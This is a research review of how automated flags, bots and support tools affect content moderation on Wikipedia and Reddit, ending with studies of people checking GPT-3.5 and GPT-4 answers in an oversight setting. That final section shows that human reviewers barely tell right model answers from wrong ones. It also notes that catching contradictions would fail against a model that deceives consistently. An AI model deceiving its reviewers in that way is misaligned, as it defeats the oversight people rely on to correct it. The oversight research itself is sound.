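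The larger estimate for the yellow flag may also be too high. Moderators don't see yellow flags by default, so a tripling of reverts would have to come from the people who switched them on. The estimates are also inconsistent. The overall jump at the yellow threshold is about 11.6 percentage points, but in separate analyses the jump was only 5.7 points for unregistered editors and 9.7 points for registered editors. If the mix of editors is the same on each side of the threshold, the overall jump can't be larger than the jumps in both groups.

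In both studies, flags made people revert more edits, but the size of the effect is uncertain and probably depends on the community. In Wang and Zhu's data, the yellow flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.5 on small editions (fewer than 100,000 edits a month) and had almost no effect on larger ones. The red flag had its clearest effect on the largest editions. Wang and Zhu suggest that moderators of large editions concentrate on removing the worst vandalism quickly, while those of small editions try to catch anything that might be damaging. A team with few edits to check has time to follow up a flag with low precision.

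### Whose edits people revert

Wikipedia's moderators have long been suspicious of unregistered editors. A guidebook to the site tells people looking for vandalism to "consider the source". TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether flags reduce what they call overprofiling, in which moderators focus on such editors and overlook the same behavior by everyone else.

| | Just below yellow | Just above yellow | Just below orange | Just above orange |
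|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered editors | 13.5% | 19.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered editors | 4.6% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 8.9 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

Below the orange threshold, people reverted edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as edits by registered editors with about the same score, but above it the rates were fairly close. The gap also narrowed at the yellow threshold. At the red threshold, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, but bots make that result doubtful.

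The gap narrowed because registered editors had many more edits reverted, not because unregistered editors had fewer. An unregistered editor was still better off without a flag. The remaining gap is also less fair than it looks, because ORES overestimates the risk from unregistered editors. Their edits are probably less damaging than registered editors' edits with the same score, so moderators who judged only the content would revert them less often at a given score. Instead, moderators reverted them more often.

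A comparison of registered editors with and without user pages gave the opposite result. New editors often have no user page, and RCFilters shows the names of editors without one in red. Just below the yellow threshold, people reverted 5.6% of edits by registered editors without a user page and 4.0% of edits by those with one. Just above it, the figures were 18.1% and 7.4%. The flag widened the gap from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

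The researchers found no clear difference at the two higher thresholds, but they had little data there. Editors with user pages made only about 1% of the edits near the orange threshold and 687 of the nearly 394,000 near the red one.

Together, the two comparisons suggest a less encouraging reading of the narrower gap. Among edits with a yellow flag, 18.1% of those by registered editors without a user page were reverted, almost the same share as for unregistered editors (19.2%). For editors with a user page, the share was only 7.4%. The yellow flag seems to have led to registered newcomers being treated about as harshly as unregistered editors already were, while the most established editors still got the benefit of the doubt. The figures come from separate models, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's summary that flags mainly affect "established editors with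 positive social signals".

TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer several explanations. Editors without user pages may not have faced much extra suspicion to begin with, or flags may replace some cues about authors and reinforce others. The tool's design could also contribute, because RCFilters lets moderators show only newcomers' edits, and a moderator who combined that filter with the yellow flag would review only flagged newcomers.

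Wang and Zhu found that flags narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered editors only at the yellow threshold, and only on small Wikipedia editions. The yellow flag widened the gap on medium-sized editions and had no detectable effect on the largest. A flagger that doesn't depend on authors' status can make moderation fairer, but these results don't show that it usually will.

### Looking more often or judging differently

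For a moderator to revert an edit, two things have to happen. Someone has to look at it, and that person has to decide that it should go. A flag could change either of these, and very different explanations fit the same result:

| | Edits that someone looks at | Share of those that people revert | Edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag changes attention: below threshold | 40% | 63% | 25% |
| Flag changes attention: above threshold | 75% | 63% | 47% |
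| Flag changes judgment: below threshold | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| Flag changes judgment: above threshold | 75% | 63% | 47% |

The figures for looking and judging are invented, but the last column matches the jump at the orange threshold. In the first explanation, moderators apply the same standard to every edit they read, and the flag only helps them find more bad ones. In the second, they read just as many edits but are much quicker to revert those with a flag. Only the second could involve automation bias. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations because they include reverts but not the edits that a moderator read and left alone.

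Some of the evidence suggests that flags work by directing moderators' attention. In their blog post, TeBlunthuis and colleagues argue that moderators already watch unregistered editors closely, so flags add most when they expose damage by editors nobody was watching. That would explain why flags had a larger effect on registered editors. Wang and Zhu also found that the yellow and orange flags had more effect on articles that few people had recently edited, where a bad edit is more likely to go unnoticed. If flags mainly changed moderators' standards, they should have had a similar effect on busy articles.

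The yellow flag had less effect on editors with user pages than on those without, which is harder to explain by attention alone. Moderators have the least reason to check editors with user pages, so if the flag only drew attention, it should have exposed the most overlooked damage among them. Moderators may have opened the flagged edits, seen an established author and given them the benefit of the doubt, or they may have seen the author's name in the list and never opened the edits.

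### Reverts that someone else undid

More reverts are an improvement only if the edits deserved to be reverted. To check this, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often someone other than the edit's author or the person who reverted it undid the revert. They called the undone reverts controversial and treated them as likely mistakes.

Flags slightly reduced the share of controversial reverts for unregistered editors, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. The researchers found no clear change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for registered editors without user pages. The orange result is also uncertain. The estimated change in the odds indicates a fall, but the paper's range in percentage points runs from a rise of 0.27 to a fall of 0.55.

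TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flags reduced the false positive rate, which they define as the share of good edits that people revert. What they measured is the share of reverts that someone undid, and the two can move in opposite directions. Consider 1,000 edits by unregistered editors on each side of the orange threshold:

| | Just below orange | Just above orange |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that people reverted | 335 | 502 |
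| Share of those reverts that a third person undid | 3.08% | 2.81% |
| Reverts that a third person undid | 10 | 14 |

Edits on either side of the threshold are nearly alike, so each group should contain about the same number of good edits. If an undone revert indicates a good edit, people wrongly reverted more good edits above the threshold than below it. By the paper's own definition, the false positive rate went up.

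The flag led to 167 extra reverts, but third parties undid only about four more than before. The extra reverts held up at least as well as the usual ones, so they don't mean that the flag made moderators careless. Most of them may have removed real damage, though moderators may also have removed a few more good edits.

It is also uncertain whether an undone revert reliably shows that the revert was wrong. A third person has to notice the revert, disagree with it and take the trouble to undo it. That person may see the same flag and defer to it, in which case controversial reverts would become rarer even if moderators' decisions had not improved. A revert also doesn't become controversial when the reverted editor restores their own work, or when a newcomer gives up and leaves. As with override rates in Reddit's logs, a low rate of controversial reverts can mean either that decisions were right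 or that nobody challenged them.

In a stronger test, independent editors would judge a sample of edits from both sides of the threshold without seeing the flag, the author or the outcome. Wikipedia already hides authors' status when volunteers label edits for ORES, so it would not need a new procedure.

### When Wikipedia's bot broke down

RCFilters leaves the decision to people, but ClueBot NG, one of English Wikipedia's most active bots, reverts vandalism by itself. In the first half of 2011 it stopped working four times, for days to weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages to see what happened without it.

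During ClueBot NG's outages, the average time to revert a bad edit almost doubled. People and other bots reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they eventually caught up. Vandalism that ClueBot NG would have removed at once could therefore stay up much longer before it was reverted.

An outage makes a better comparison than a community's decision to adopt a bot, since moderators didn't choose when it would happen. The results suggest that the bot mostly saved time on vandalism that others would have found anyway. That conclusion applies to Wikipedia in 2011, when many volunteers and several other tools also checked edits. Assuming the same would be riskier for a system where nobody else looks at an item after the software lets it through.

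The outages also came soon after ClueBot NG started work in November 2010, so volunteers had had little time to lose the habit of looking for vandalism. An outage after ten years of dependence on the bot might have gone worse.

### When the bot arrived

*The Effect of Learning Machines on Online Community Governance* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2021) examines the longer-run effects of ClueBot NG, a bot that learns from examples. It compares 264 frequently vandalized English Wikipedia articles with their French counterparts from 2007 to 2018. ClueBot NG replaced a rule-based bot on English Wikipedia but never operated on French Wikipedia. According to the study, the old bot caught about 5% of vandalism and the new one about 40%.

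After the new bot arrived, English articles received less vandalism relative to French ones, and the community as a whole responded to it faster. But human editors responded a reported 339% more slowly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the bot displaced and discouraged the people who had been fighting vandalism.

The 339% figure is unreliable. It treats a coefficient of 3.391 as a percentage increase, but the model uses the logarithm of response time, so the coefficient means a roughly thirtyfold increase, which seems implausibly large. The model also appears to include years in which nobody vandalized an article, since the estimated shares of all three kinds of vandalism rise after the bot's arrival. Shares that add up to 100% can't all rise. If the researchers recorded a response time of zero for years without vandalism, the estimate could be badly off.

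Even a real slowdown would not prove that people had become less diligent. Suppose editors used to remove obscenities within a minute and false birth dates within two days. If a bot takes over the obscenities, the editors' average response time rises sharply even though they find false dates as quickly as before. The study's results suggest this kind of shift, since the bot reduced large-scale deletions and changes, which it could detect easily, much more than it reduced misinformation. To learn whether editors had relaxed, researchers would have to compare how quickly people caught the same kind of subtle vandalism before and after the bot was introduced.

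### When subreddits adopted bots

On Reddit, human moderators seem to have become more active after bots took over some of their work. The evidence comes from a study of 156 subreddits that has appeared in several versions, with somewhat different results.

| Version | Enforcing rules | Explaining and supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Dissertation (2021) and conference paper (2022) | 20.2% more | 14.9% more |
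| Journal article (online 2024, in print 2025) | 20.9% more | More, but only in larger communities |

The early figures appear in He's dissertation, *Online Platform Policy and User Engagement* (2021), and in a conference paper, *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*. The journal version is *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (He, Hong and Raghu, 2024). The increase in rule enforcement is almost the same in all three. The increase in support for members is less secure, because the journal version limits it to larger communities.

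According to the dissertation, when a bot removed a post, it left a public comment to notify the author, so the first such comments showed when a subreddit had started to use a bot. A language model then sorted human moderators' comments from 2013 and 2014 by whether they enforced a rule or offered help. The analysis compared changes in moderators' activity in subreddits that adopted a bot with changes over the same period in subreddits that had not.

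According to the abstract of *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, the extra enforcement mainly concerned subjective rules, which makes sense if bots handle the simple rules and leave moderators more time for the others. In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, lead researcher Qinglai He described moderating a subreddit during the project. The subreddit's most important rule was that visualizations had to be high quality, and its moderators mostly enforced that rule without bots because quality is so hard to define.

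The bots may not have caused all of the increase. Moderators choose when to adopt a bot, and may do so because their community is growing or because they have decided to enforce the rules more strictly. In either case, they might have become more active even without the bot. The study's comparison with other subreddits controls for changes that affected all of Reddit, but not for a policy change by one moderation team.

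Comment counts also miss some moderation work, such as silent removals. A moderator who started explaining each removal would appear more active even if the number of removals stayed the same. The study did not test whether the additional enforcement was correct. A moderator can use spare time to judge difficult posts more carefully, or to remove more posts that should have stayed up.

The journal version also reports that moderators stayed on longer after their communities adopted bots. The longer tenure could matter as much as the extra activity, since judging subjective rules takes experience. The finding also counts against the worry that volunteers lose interest once software does part of their job.

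This is compatible with the slower human responses on Wikipedia, because the Reddit study measured how much moderators did, while the Wikipedia study measured how quickly they did it. Moderators who leave the easy cases to a bot and spend their time on hard ones could well do more work and take longer over it.

### Review before publication

In 2008, German Wikipedia adopted Flagged Revisions, a system that hides edits by untrusted users from readers until a trusted user has reviewed them. It selects edits for review based on the author's standing rather than a prediction about the content, so every newcomer has to wait.

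*Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) investigates why Wikipedia's Flagged Revisions, a system that holds some edits for review before most readers see them, fell out of favor. After a one-year trial, German Wikipedians voted 905 to 362 to keep it, and it eventually spread to 25 language editions. An earlier statistical study had found that it substantially reduced the vandalism readers saw, with little sign that it drove editors away. Support still declined, and in 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped introducing it on additional editions.

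Tran and colleagues concluded from archived discussions and seven interviews that Flagged Revisions conflicted with communities' norms, policies and ways of rewarding contributors. Many volunteers worried about its effect on the growth of their communities, although the statistics gave little support to that fear. The system kept vandalism out of sight but lost volunteers' support, and a review system that depends on volunteers needs their continued support as well as good results.

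## Trials of tools built to support moderators

ClueBot NG and Flagged Revisions were already running on Wikipedia when researchers studied them. Other researchers have built their own tools, which let them choose who used a tool and what to compare it with. Some of these tools help moderators set up a flagger or find violations. Others affect how many moderators judge a post or which complaints reach them.

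### Deciding when to trust a model

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) mention in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that they once connected a toxic-comment detection model to a subreddit. It reported so many harmless comments that the moderators asked them to shut it down. Their alternative is *conditional delegation*, in which people decide in advance where a model may act. In the version they tested, people list keywords, and the software reports a comment only if it contains a keyword and the model predicts that it is toxic.

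Suppose 400 comments contain the word "idiot" and 200 of them are attacks. A keyword rule reports all 400, so its precision is 50%. If the model recognizes 180 of the attacks and wrongly marks 20 of the other comments, the combined rule reports 200 comments with a precision of 90%. It would probably not report the comment about scrolling "like an idiot", but it misses 20 attacks that the keyword rule catches. With the same keywords, a combined rule can never catch more violations than either the keywords or the model alone. Lai and colleagues accepted this loss because volunteers have little time, and concentrated on precision.

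In a test of the idea, 240 crowdworkers each had to write at least ten rules. The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half the participants wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate. Some participants wrote plain keyword rules without seeing the model's predictions. The others could search for a word and see which comments the model classified as toxic. Some of these also saw the words that led to each prediction, and some saw a list of the 15 words that most often led the model to classify a comment as toxic.

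| Combined rules compared with | Wikipedia comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | More precise | More precise |
| Keyword rules alone | More precise | No more precise, and less precise as a set when people saw the list of 15 words |

On Wikipedia, combining word rules with the model worked better than using either alone. Even a rule based on the word "you" was useful there, because the model could often distinguish attacks from ordinary uses of the word. On Reddit, the model was too inaccurate to add much. Two slurs were such reliable signs of toxicity that a rule reporting every comment containing either one would have earned participants more than a rule that also used the model.

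Lai and colleagues suggest that the list of 15 words led people to adopt frequent words without checking them. Their main example, a swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments, is weak because participants who saw only the model's predictions chose it just as often. But people who saw the list chose more of the words on it, which is better evidence that it influenced them.

Participants were about as confident in the model on Reddit as on Wikipedia, although it made many more mistakes on Reddit. But they had only about ten minutes with the comments, and most knew little about moderation. Moderators who had read their community's comments for years might notice a bad model sooner.

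### Testing a rule on past posts

Moderators had no way to preview AutoModerator rules, so two of the five whom Song and colleagues interviewed submitted test posts from throwaway accounts. This method covers only the cases a moderator thinks of. Song and colleagues' tool, ModSandbox, instead runs a draft rule on the community's past posts without changing them.

The tool also flags likely mistakes. The moderator supplies a few examples of posts that the rule should catch, and a language model measures how close every other post is to them in meaning. A post that resembles the examples but isn't caught is probably a miss, and a caught post that doesn't resemble them is probably a false alarm. Moderators can collect the mistakes to look for patterns and can see which part of the rule caught each post.

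This would help with the earlier rule that hid a new member's question about a gift card scam. The moderator could exempt comments that contain "scam", run the rule again, and see whether it still catches the question and how much old spam it now lets through.

Song and colleagues compared ModSandbox with a basic version in a study of 20 active moderators. Those with ModSandbox could find likely errors more easily and wrote more consistent and more sophisticated rules. With so few people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only large differences. More sophisticated rules also have a drawback in a team where only one or two people can read the configuration.

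Past posts don't include evasions that people invent in response to a rule, such as "pr0mo code". The ranking also depends on the moderator's examples, so if they all concern gift cards, a cryptocurrency scam may appear far down the list of likely misses.

### Learning from other communities' removals

*Crossmod* (2019) describes a flagger that learns from moderators' past removals in many subreddits. Its designers interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about the limits of their existing tools. They then combined many classifiers, each predicting whether a particular community's moderators would remove a comment. If most classifiers predict removal, the comment probably breaks a norm that many subreddits share. Park and colleagues later used a similar vote among classifiers to estimate how many violations nobody had removed.

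This approach lets a new subreddit benefit from decisions made elsewhere before it has many of its own, though it is less useful for unusual local rules. It can also pass on other moderators' mistakes. An abusive comment that stayed up because nobody read it counts as acceptable in the training data.

Crossmod's designers tested it on simulated live conversations from two large subreddits, and four moderators reviewed the results. A test like this can show whether moderators agree with the tool's flags. To learn whether the tool improves their judgment, researchers would also need moderators to judge the same comments without it.

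### Stepping in before a violation

A flagger can also direct moderators to a discussion before anyone has broken a rule. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (Schluger, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype that forecasts which civil conversations on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, are likely to turn hostile. The moderators interviewed for the paper already watched some discussions and stepped in to calm them, but doing this across a large site takes too much time.

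Holding every comment for approval would also prevent harm, but it takes even more work. Schluger and colleagues report that the New York Times, even with algorithmic help, accepted comments only on top stories and only for eight hours on weekdays.

A forecast is harder to check than an ordinary flag. If AutoModerator reports an insult, the moderator can read the comment and decide whether it is one. But there is no violation to look for when the prototype flags a conversation that is still civil, and a moderator who expects trouble may read hostility into ordinary disagreement. Schluger and colleagues discuss the risk that moderators would close a discussion or blame someone for something that had not happened.

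A moderator's intervention also makes it hard to tell whether the forecast was right. Suppose the tool marks ten conversations, a moderator steps into all of them, and two still end in personal attacks. The other eight may have been false alarms, or the moderator may have prevented eight attacks. To find out, researchers would have to leave a random sample of the marked conversations alone. Schluger and colleagues instead showed the prototype to moderators and asked how it might fit into their work. The moderators saw strengths and drawbacks, but their feedback can't show whether the tool would make discussions more civil.

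*Post Guidance for Online Communities* studies Reddit's prompts to authors who are still writing. If a rule flags a draft by mistake, the author finds out at once and can reword it. But if the author gives up instead, moderators have no post to restore.

### Sending contested posts to a panel

Moderators usually decide alone, even on posts that would divide their team. *Venire* presents a tool that picks out the posts most in need of several opinions. It works on top of Reddit's moderation queue in four steps:

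1. A model predicts how each member of the team would decide on a reported comment. It has learned from past decisions, each labeled with the moderator who made it.
2. The software combines these predictions into *M*, the share of the team that would probably remove the comment.
3. A moderator reads the comment, chooses to approve or remove it, and chooses whether to start a panel. If the moderator declines, the software recommends one anyway when it expects the team to be split or expects at least 80% of the team to disagree with the decision.
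4. In a panel, other moderators vote without seeing how their colleagues voted, and the majority decides.

The designers compared several ways to choose cases for panels. The two main ones work as follows, where the first moderator's decision is 1 for removal and 0 for approval:

```
expected reversal     = |decision − M|
expected disagreement ≈ 2 × M × (1 − M)
```

Suppose a moderator approves two comments. The model predicts that 80% of the team would remove the first and 50% would remove the second. The first comment scores 0.8 on expected reversal and 0.32 on expected disagreement, while the second scores 0.5 on both. Ranking cases by expected reversal would send the first comment to a panel before the second, while ranking them by expected disagreement would send the second before the first.

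The designers compared these methods by simulating moderation on comments that several people had already rated. They treated one person's rating as the first moderator's decision. If the comment went to a panel, they drew a second rating, and a third if the first two differed. They then counted how often the outcome matched the majority of all the comment's ratings.

Ranking by expected reversal worked best. Ranking by expected disagreement uncovered more disagreements than random selection did, but hardly made decisions more consistent. A short calculation shows why. It assumes that the panelists are random members of a large team:

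| How the team would split | One moderator matches the majority | A panel of three matches the majority | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 5% | 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 |
| 80% to 20% | 80% | 89.6% | 9.6 |
| 55% to 45% | 55% | 57.5% | 2.5 |

When a team is almost evenly split, a panel's decision depends on who happens to be on it. A panel is most useful when a clear majority of the team disagrees with the first moderator, and the expected-reversal score is meant to identify those cases.

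The designers ran the simulation on two sets of comments:

| | Toxicity comments | r/ChangeMyView comments |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the comment toxic? | Does it break the rule against rudeness and hostility? |
| Raters | 17,280 | 34 crowdworkers |
| Data | 107,620 comments with five ratings each | 3,280 training comments with one rating each, and 200 test comments with ten each |
| Share of cases that needed a panel to come close to the consistency of panels for every case | Just over 30% | About 60% |

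The r/ChangeMyView result is the better guide to what a subreddit could expect, because crowdworkers applied a real rule and the training data, like a moderation log, contained one decision per comment. More panels may have been needed because of the smaller dataset, the single ratings or the different question, but the designers did not test these separately. Every panel takes at least one extra vote, so volunteers who already have a backlog would take on a lot of extra work, at least 60 votes for every 100 cases, compared with about 30 in the toxicity simulation.

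The model was also poor at predicting which r/ChangeMyView comments would divide people. It was right 62% of the time, the same as the crowdworkers. But its published precision and recall imply that only about 39% of the comments were divisive, so always predicting agreement would have been right about 61% of the time. The simulation still beat random selection because expected reversal depends mainly on predicting the majority's view, which the model got right for 77% of comments.

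Consistency is also different from accuracy. The simulation counted the majority's view as correct, so a group that shared a wrong reading of the rule would get a perfect score.

### How moderators used the predictions

The designers then ran a think-aloud study, in which people describe their reasoning as they work. Six moderators spent about 20 minutes each acting as new members of the r/ChangeMyView team and judging real reported comments. For this study, the model was trained on the subreddit's own log.

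All six moderators started panels when they were unsure. Five said that the predictions influenced whether they started one, most often when the model predicted that the team would disagree with them. Four also took a prediction of agreement as a reason not to start a panel. Skipping the panel saves colleagues' time, but the model learned from the team's past decisions, so it may repeat an old mistake and discourage the moderator from asking anyone else.

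The designers argue that a prediction should tell moderators how their colleagues would vote but should not change their own view of the comment, because the model has no information that the moderators lack. They conclude that participants mostly used the predictions this way. But one participant, describing cases where they were unsure about a comment and the model seemed certain, said, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts".

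That kind of deference could undermine the secret vote. Panelists can't see each other's votes, but they can all open the same chart of predictions before voting. If three unsure moderators follow the chart, the panel will appear unanimous although nobody has made an independent judgment. The designers acknowledge that people may be biased without realizing it. Two participants tried to avoid this by deciding before they looked at the chart. The software could make everyone do the same by hiding the chart until they had voted.

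In earlier interviews with eight moderators, most liked the idea of panels, and four thought the tool could help train new colleagues. They also worried about delay. One pointed out that if an answer takes three days, the discussion is already over. Another doubted that building consensus was always worth the effort, and did not mind if a fellow moderator made some decisions differently.

### Asking more of people who appeal

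Handling complaints also takes up moderators' time. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with moderators on appeals from permanently banned users. The moderators said that a user could appeal in one sentence, while moderators had to read the user's history, ask questions and often put up with abuse.

AppealMod evens out this effort. When a banned user appeals, a bot replies with a link to a form. The form asks which rule the user broke, what led to their behavior and how they might act differently. It also shows five comments and asks which of them the community should allow. The bot hides the appeal from moderators until the user completes the form. It then sends them the appeal with a summary of the answers, and a moderator still makes the decision.

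The researchers tested AppealMod for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a picture-sharing subreddit with over 29 million members. They randomly assigned 880 users who appealed a ban to either the usual process or AppealMod.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators could see | 438 | 131 |
| Visible appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
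| Visible appeals with toxic wording | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

AppealMod cut the number of appeals moderators had to read by 70%. The conversations that followed were about as long as before, so moderators saved time by having fewer of them. They also saw far less abuse, although the automated classifier used to measure it sometimes mistakes a quotation for an insult.

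### Whether AppealMod also discouraged valid appeals

The AppealMod trial does not establish whether the tool reduces the number of successful appeals. Under the usual process, 48 appeals succeeded (11.0%), compared with 42 (9.5%) under AppealMod. Atreja and colleagues conclude that AppealMod did not reduce the number because this difference was not statistically significant. However, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points, which would halve the number of successful appeals, to a rise of about 2.5, which would increase it by nearly a quarter.

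Similar totals could also hide a change in who succeeded. Moderators granted 11% of the appeals they saw under the usual process and 32% under AppealMod. The rate may have risen because weak appeals dropped out, but the form may also have led moderators to grant appeals they would otherwise have refused. For example, if AppealMod discouraged 15 people who would otherwise have been allowed back and helped nine others to return, the total would have fallen only from 48 to 42.

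To see who gave up, the researchers trained a classifier on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. People with more promising messages were more likely to complete the form, which supports the idea that the form mainly discouraged weak appeals. But by their fitted equation, about 34% of people with an even chance of success would also give up, compared with about 74% of those with almost no chance.

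Atreja and colleagues describe the people who gave up as insincere or toxic, but by their own classification 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals contained no toxic language, and they did not measure sincerity directly. They acknowledge that some people may have struggled because the form was in English. Others may not have known why they were banned. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know the reason, so the researchers added a question that made users copy it from the ban message. Moderators could settle much of the uncertainty by judging a random sample of the abandoned appeals, which the bot archived.

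### What appeals reveal about mistakes

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. The moderators in the design interviews were more likely to lift a ban if the user apologized and understood the rules, and less likely if the user denied having done anything wrong. This is a reasonable way to decide who deserves a second chance, but it works badly for users banned by mistake, who have nothing to apologize for. AppealMod's questions about the user's behavior create the same problem.

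Appeals sometimes uncover mistakes. One moderator said that the team might have banned someone because it "simply did not get the joke". To learn from appeals, a team would need to record whether it lifted each ban because the ban was a mistake or because it forgave the user. Otherwise, using successful appeals to correct a flagger would train it not to flag behavior that the moderators had only forgiven.

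Friction also makes the number of appeals harder to interpret. The r/pics moderators saw 70% fewer appeals under AppealMod, although their banning decisions had not changed. A team that judged its bans by the number of complaints would wrongly conclude that its bans had improved.

### What each trial measured

| Tool | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional delegation | Crowdworkers | Precision of the rules they wrote, checked against labeled comments |
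| ModSandbox | Moderators | Quality of their rules and how useful they found the tool |
| Crossmod | Moderators | Agreement between the flagger and moderators |
| Derailment prototype | Moderators | Their opinions of the tool |
| Venire, simulations | Crowdworkers and other paid or volunteer raters | Agreement with the majority, and the number of panels needed |
| Venire, think-aloud | Moderators | Their own accounts of how they used it |
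| AppealMod | Moderators and banned users on r/pics | Number of appeals seen, answered and granted, and exposure to abuse |

None of these trials had moderators judge the same posts with and without a tool and then compared their decisions with an independent standard. The conditional delegation experiment came closest because it checked people's work against existing labels, but it assessed rules they wrote in advance rather than decisions on individual posts.

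The most precise results on rules and panels come from studies with crowdworkers rather than moderators. Crowdworkers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but they don't know a community's history or have to face its members after a bad decision. The studies with moderators were more realistic but mostly small. AppealMod has the strongest evidence on workload of the group because it used random assignment with real moderators in a live community.

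Moderators' approval is weaker evidence of whether a tool works. Atreja and colleagues note that moderators found machine-learning tools hard to understand and control even when the tools outperformed keyword rules, so moderators might reject a tool that would help them. They might also welcome one whose mistakes they can't see. After the trial, the r/pics team asked for AppealMod to handle all ban appeals, but the team had never seen the 311 appeals that users abandoned.

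## Studies of people reviewing AI outputs with AI flags

Researchers who study AI oversight can often measure people's accuracy more directly than the tool trials in online communities did, because they can use questions that experts have already answered. Participants usually get more information than a flag would give them, such as a proposed answer, a verdict or a list of evidence. Companies that run AI systems have also begun to publish records of human review, which come from more realistic settings but seldom show who was right.

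### Questioning an AI that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would already know the answers.

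Participants first guessed the answer to each question and said how confident they were. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked and gave a final answer, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and they gave each person four questions, exactly three of which it had answered correctly.

Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments by an AI model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Here participants already believed the AI was probably right, so confirmation bias would look much like automation bias.

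| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after the conversation, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after the conversation, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The model made people more accurate, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Across both groups they scored 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. The difference between the two groups was too small to count as a reliable improvement. The half of participants who knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning did no better than the rest.

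The published totals show where people gained and lost. The model was wrong 192 times, once per person, and people gave the right answer in 72 of those cases, or 38%. For their overall score to be 71%, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers, or 18%. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, their sensitivity was low:

```
d′ = z(0.38) − z(0.18) ≈ 0.6
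```

People could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so no choice of criterion would have helped much. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best criterion under the formula from the theory section rejects only about one wrong answer in 15, which gives an accuracy barely above 75%. If accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a correct one, people should have rejected more answers, but they would have lost many correct ones.

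People who read the two arguments moved less toward the model's answer, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis in advance, so that result is tentative and needs repeating.

### How people caught the model's mistakes

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had earlier got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so the participant could simply have agreed with it. Another 12 involved slips, outside help or prior knowledge, or produced nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies to several questions.

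Looking for contradictions works only while models contradict themselves. The researchers point out that it would do little against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

The researchers also looked for questioning strategies that others could copy. They gave GPT-3.5 one conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's approach on 72 new questions. Only one participant's approach came close to adding the ten percentage points needed for the bonus, raising accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think this person's unusually long conversations gave the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer, and did not attribute the gain to a new way of checking claims.

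An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had given a more hopeful result, with people and a model together doing better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it stops improving on the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question the reviewer can.

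### Searching the web after seeing the answer

The second experiment gave people more time, better sources and more money. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, in much the same four fields. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, before giving a final estimate. They earned $17.50 per question.

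About half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list included an instruction to look up the two words that differed between the options.

| Help | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
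| Web search only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4 alone, with no person | 75% | |

The research questions did not help. Among the first 67 participants, those given the questions did slightly worse than those without them. The gap disappeared among the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned $15 extra for each correct answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have helped.

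More troublingly, 20 minutes of research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. For example, a wrong answer about surgery might contain five true statements and one false step, and a person who checks only the true statements could become more convinced of the wrong conclusion.

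The main experiment can't show how much of this confidence came from seeing GPT-4's answer, since people can also find support online for wrong ideas of their own. The only comparison group was ten people who worked without AI help, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

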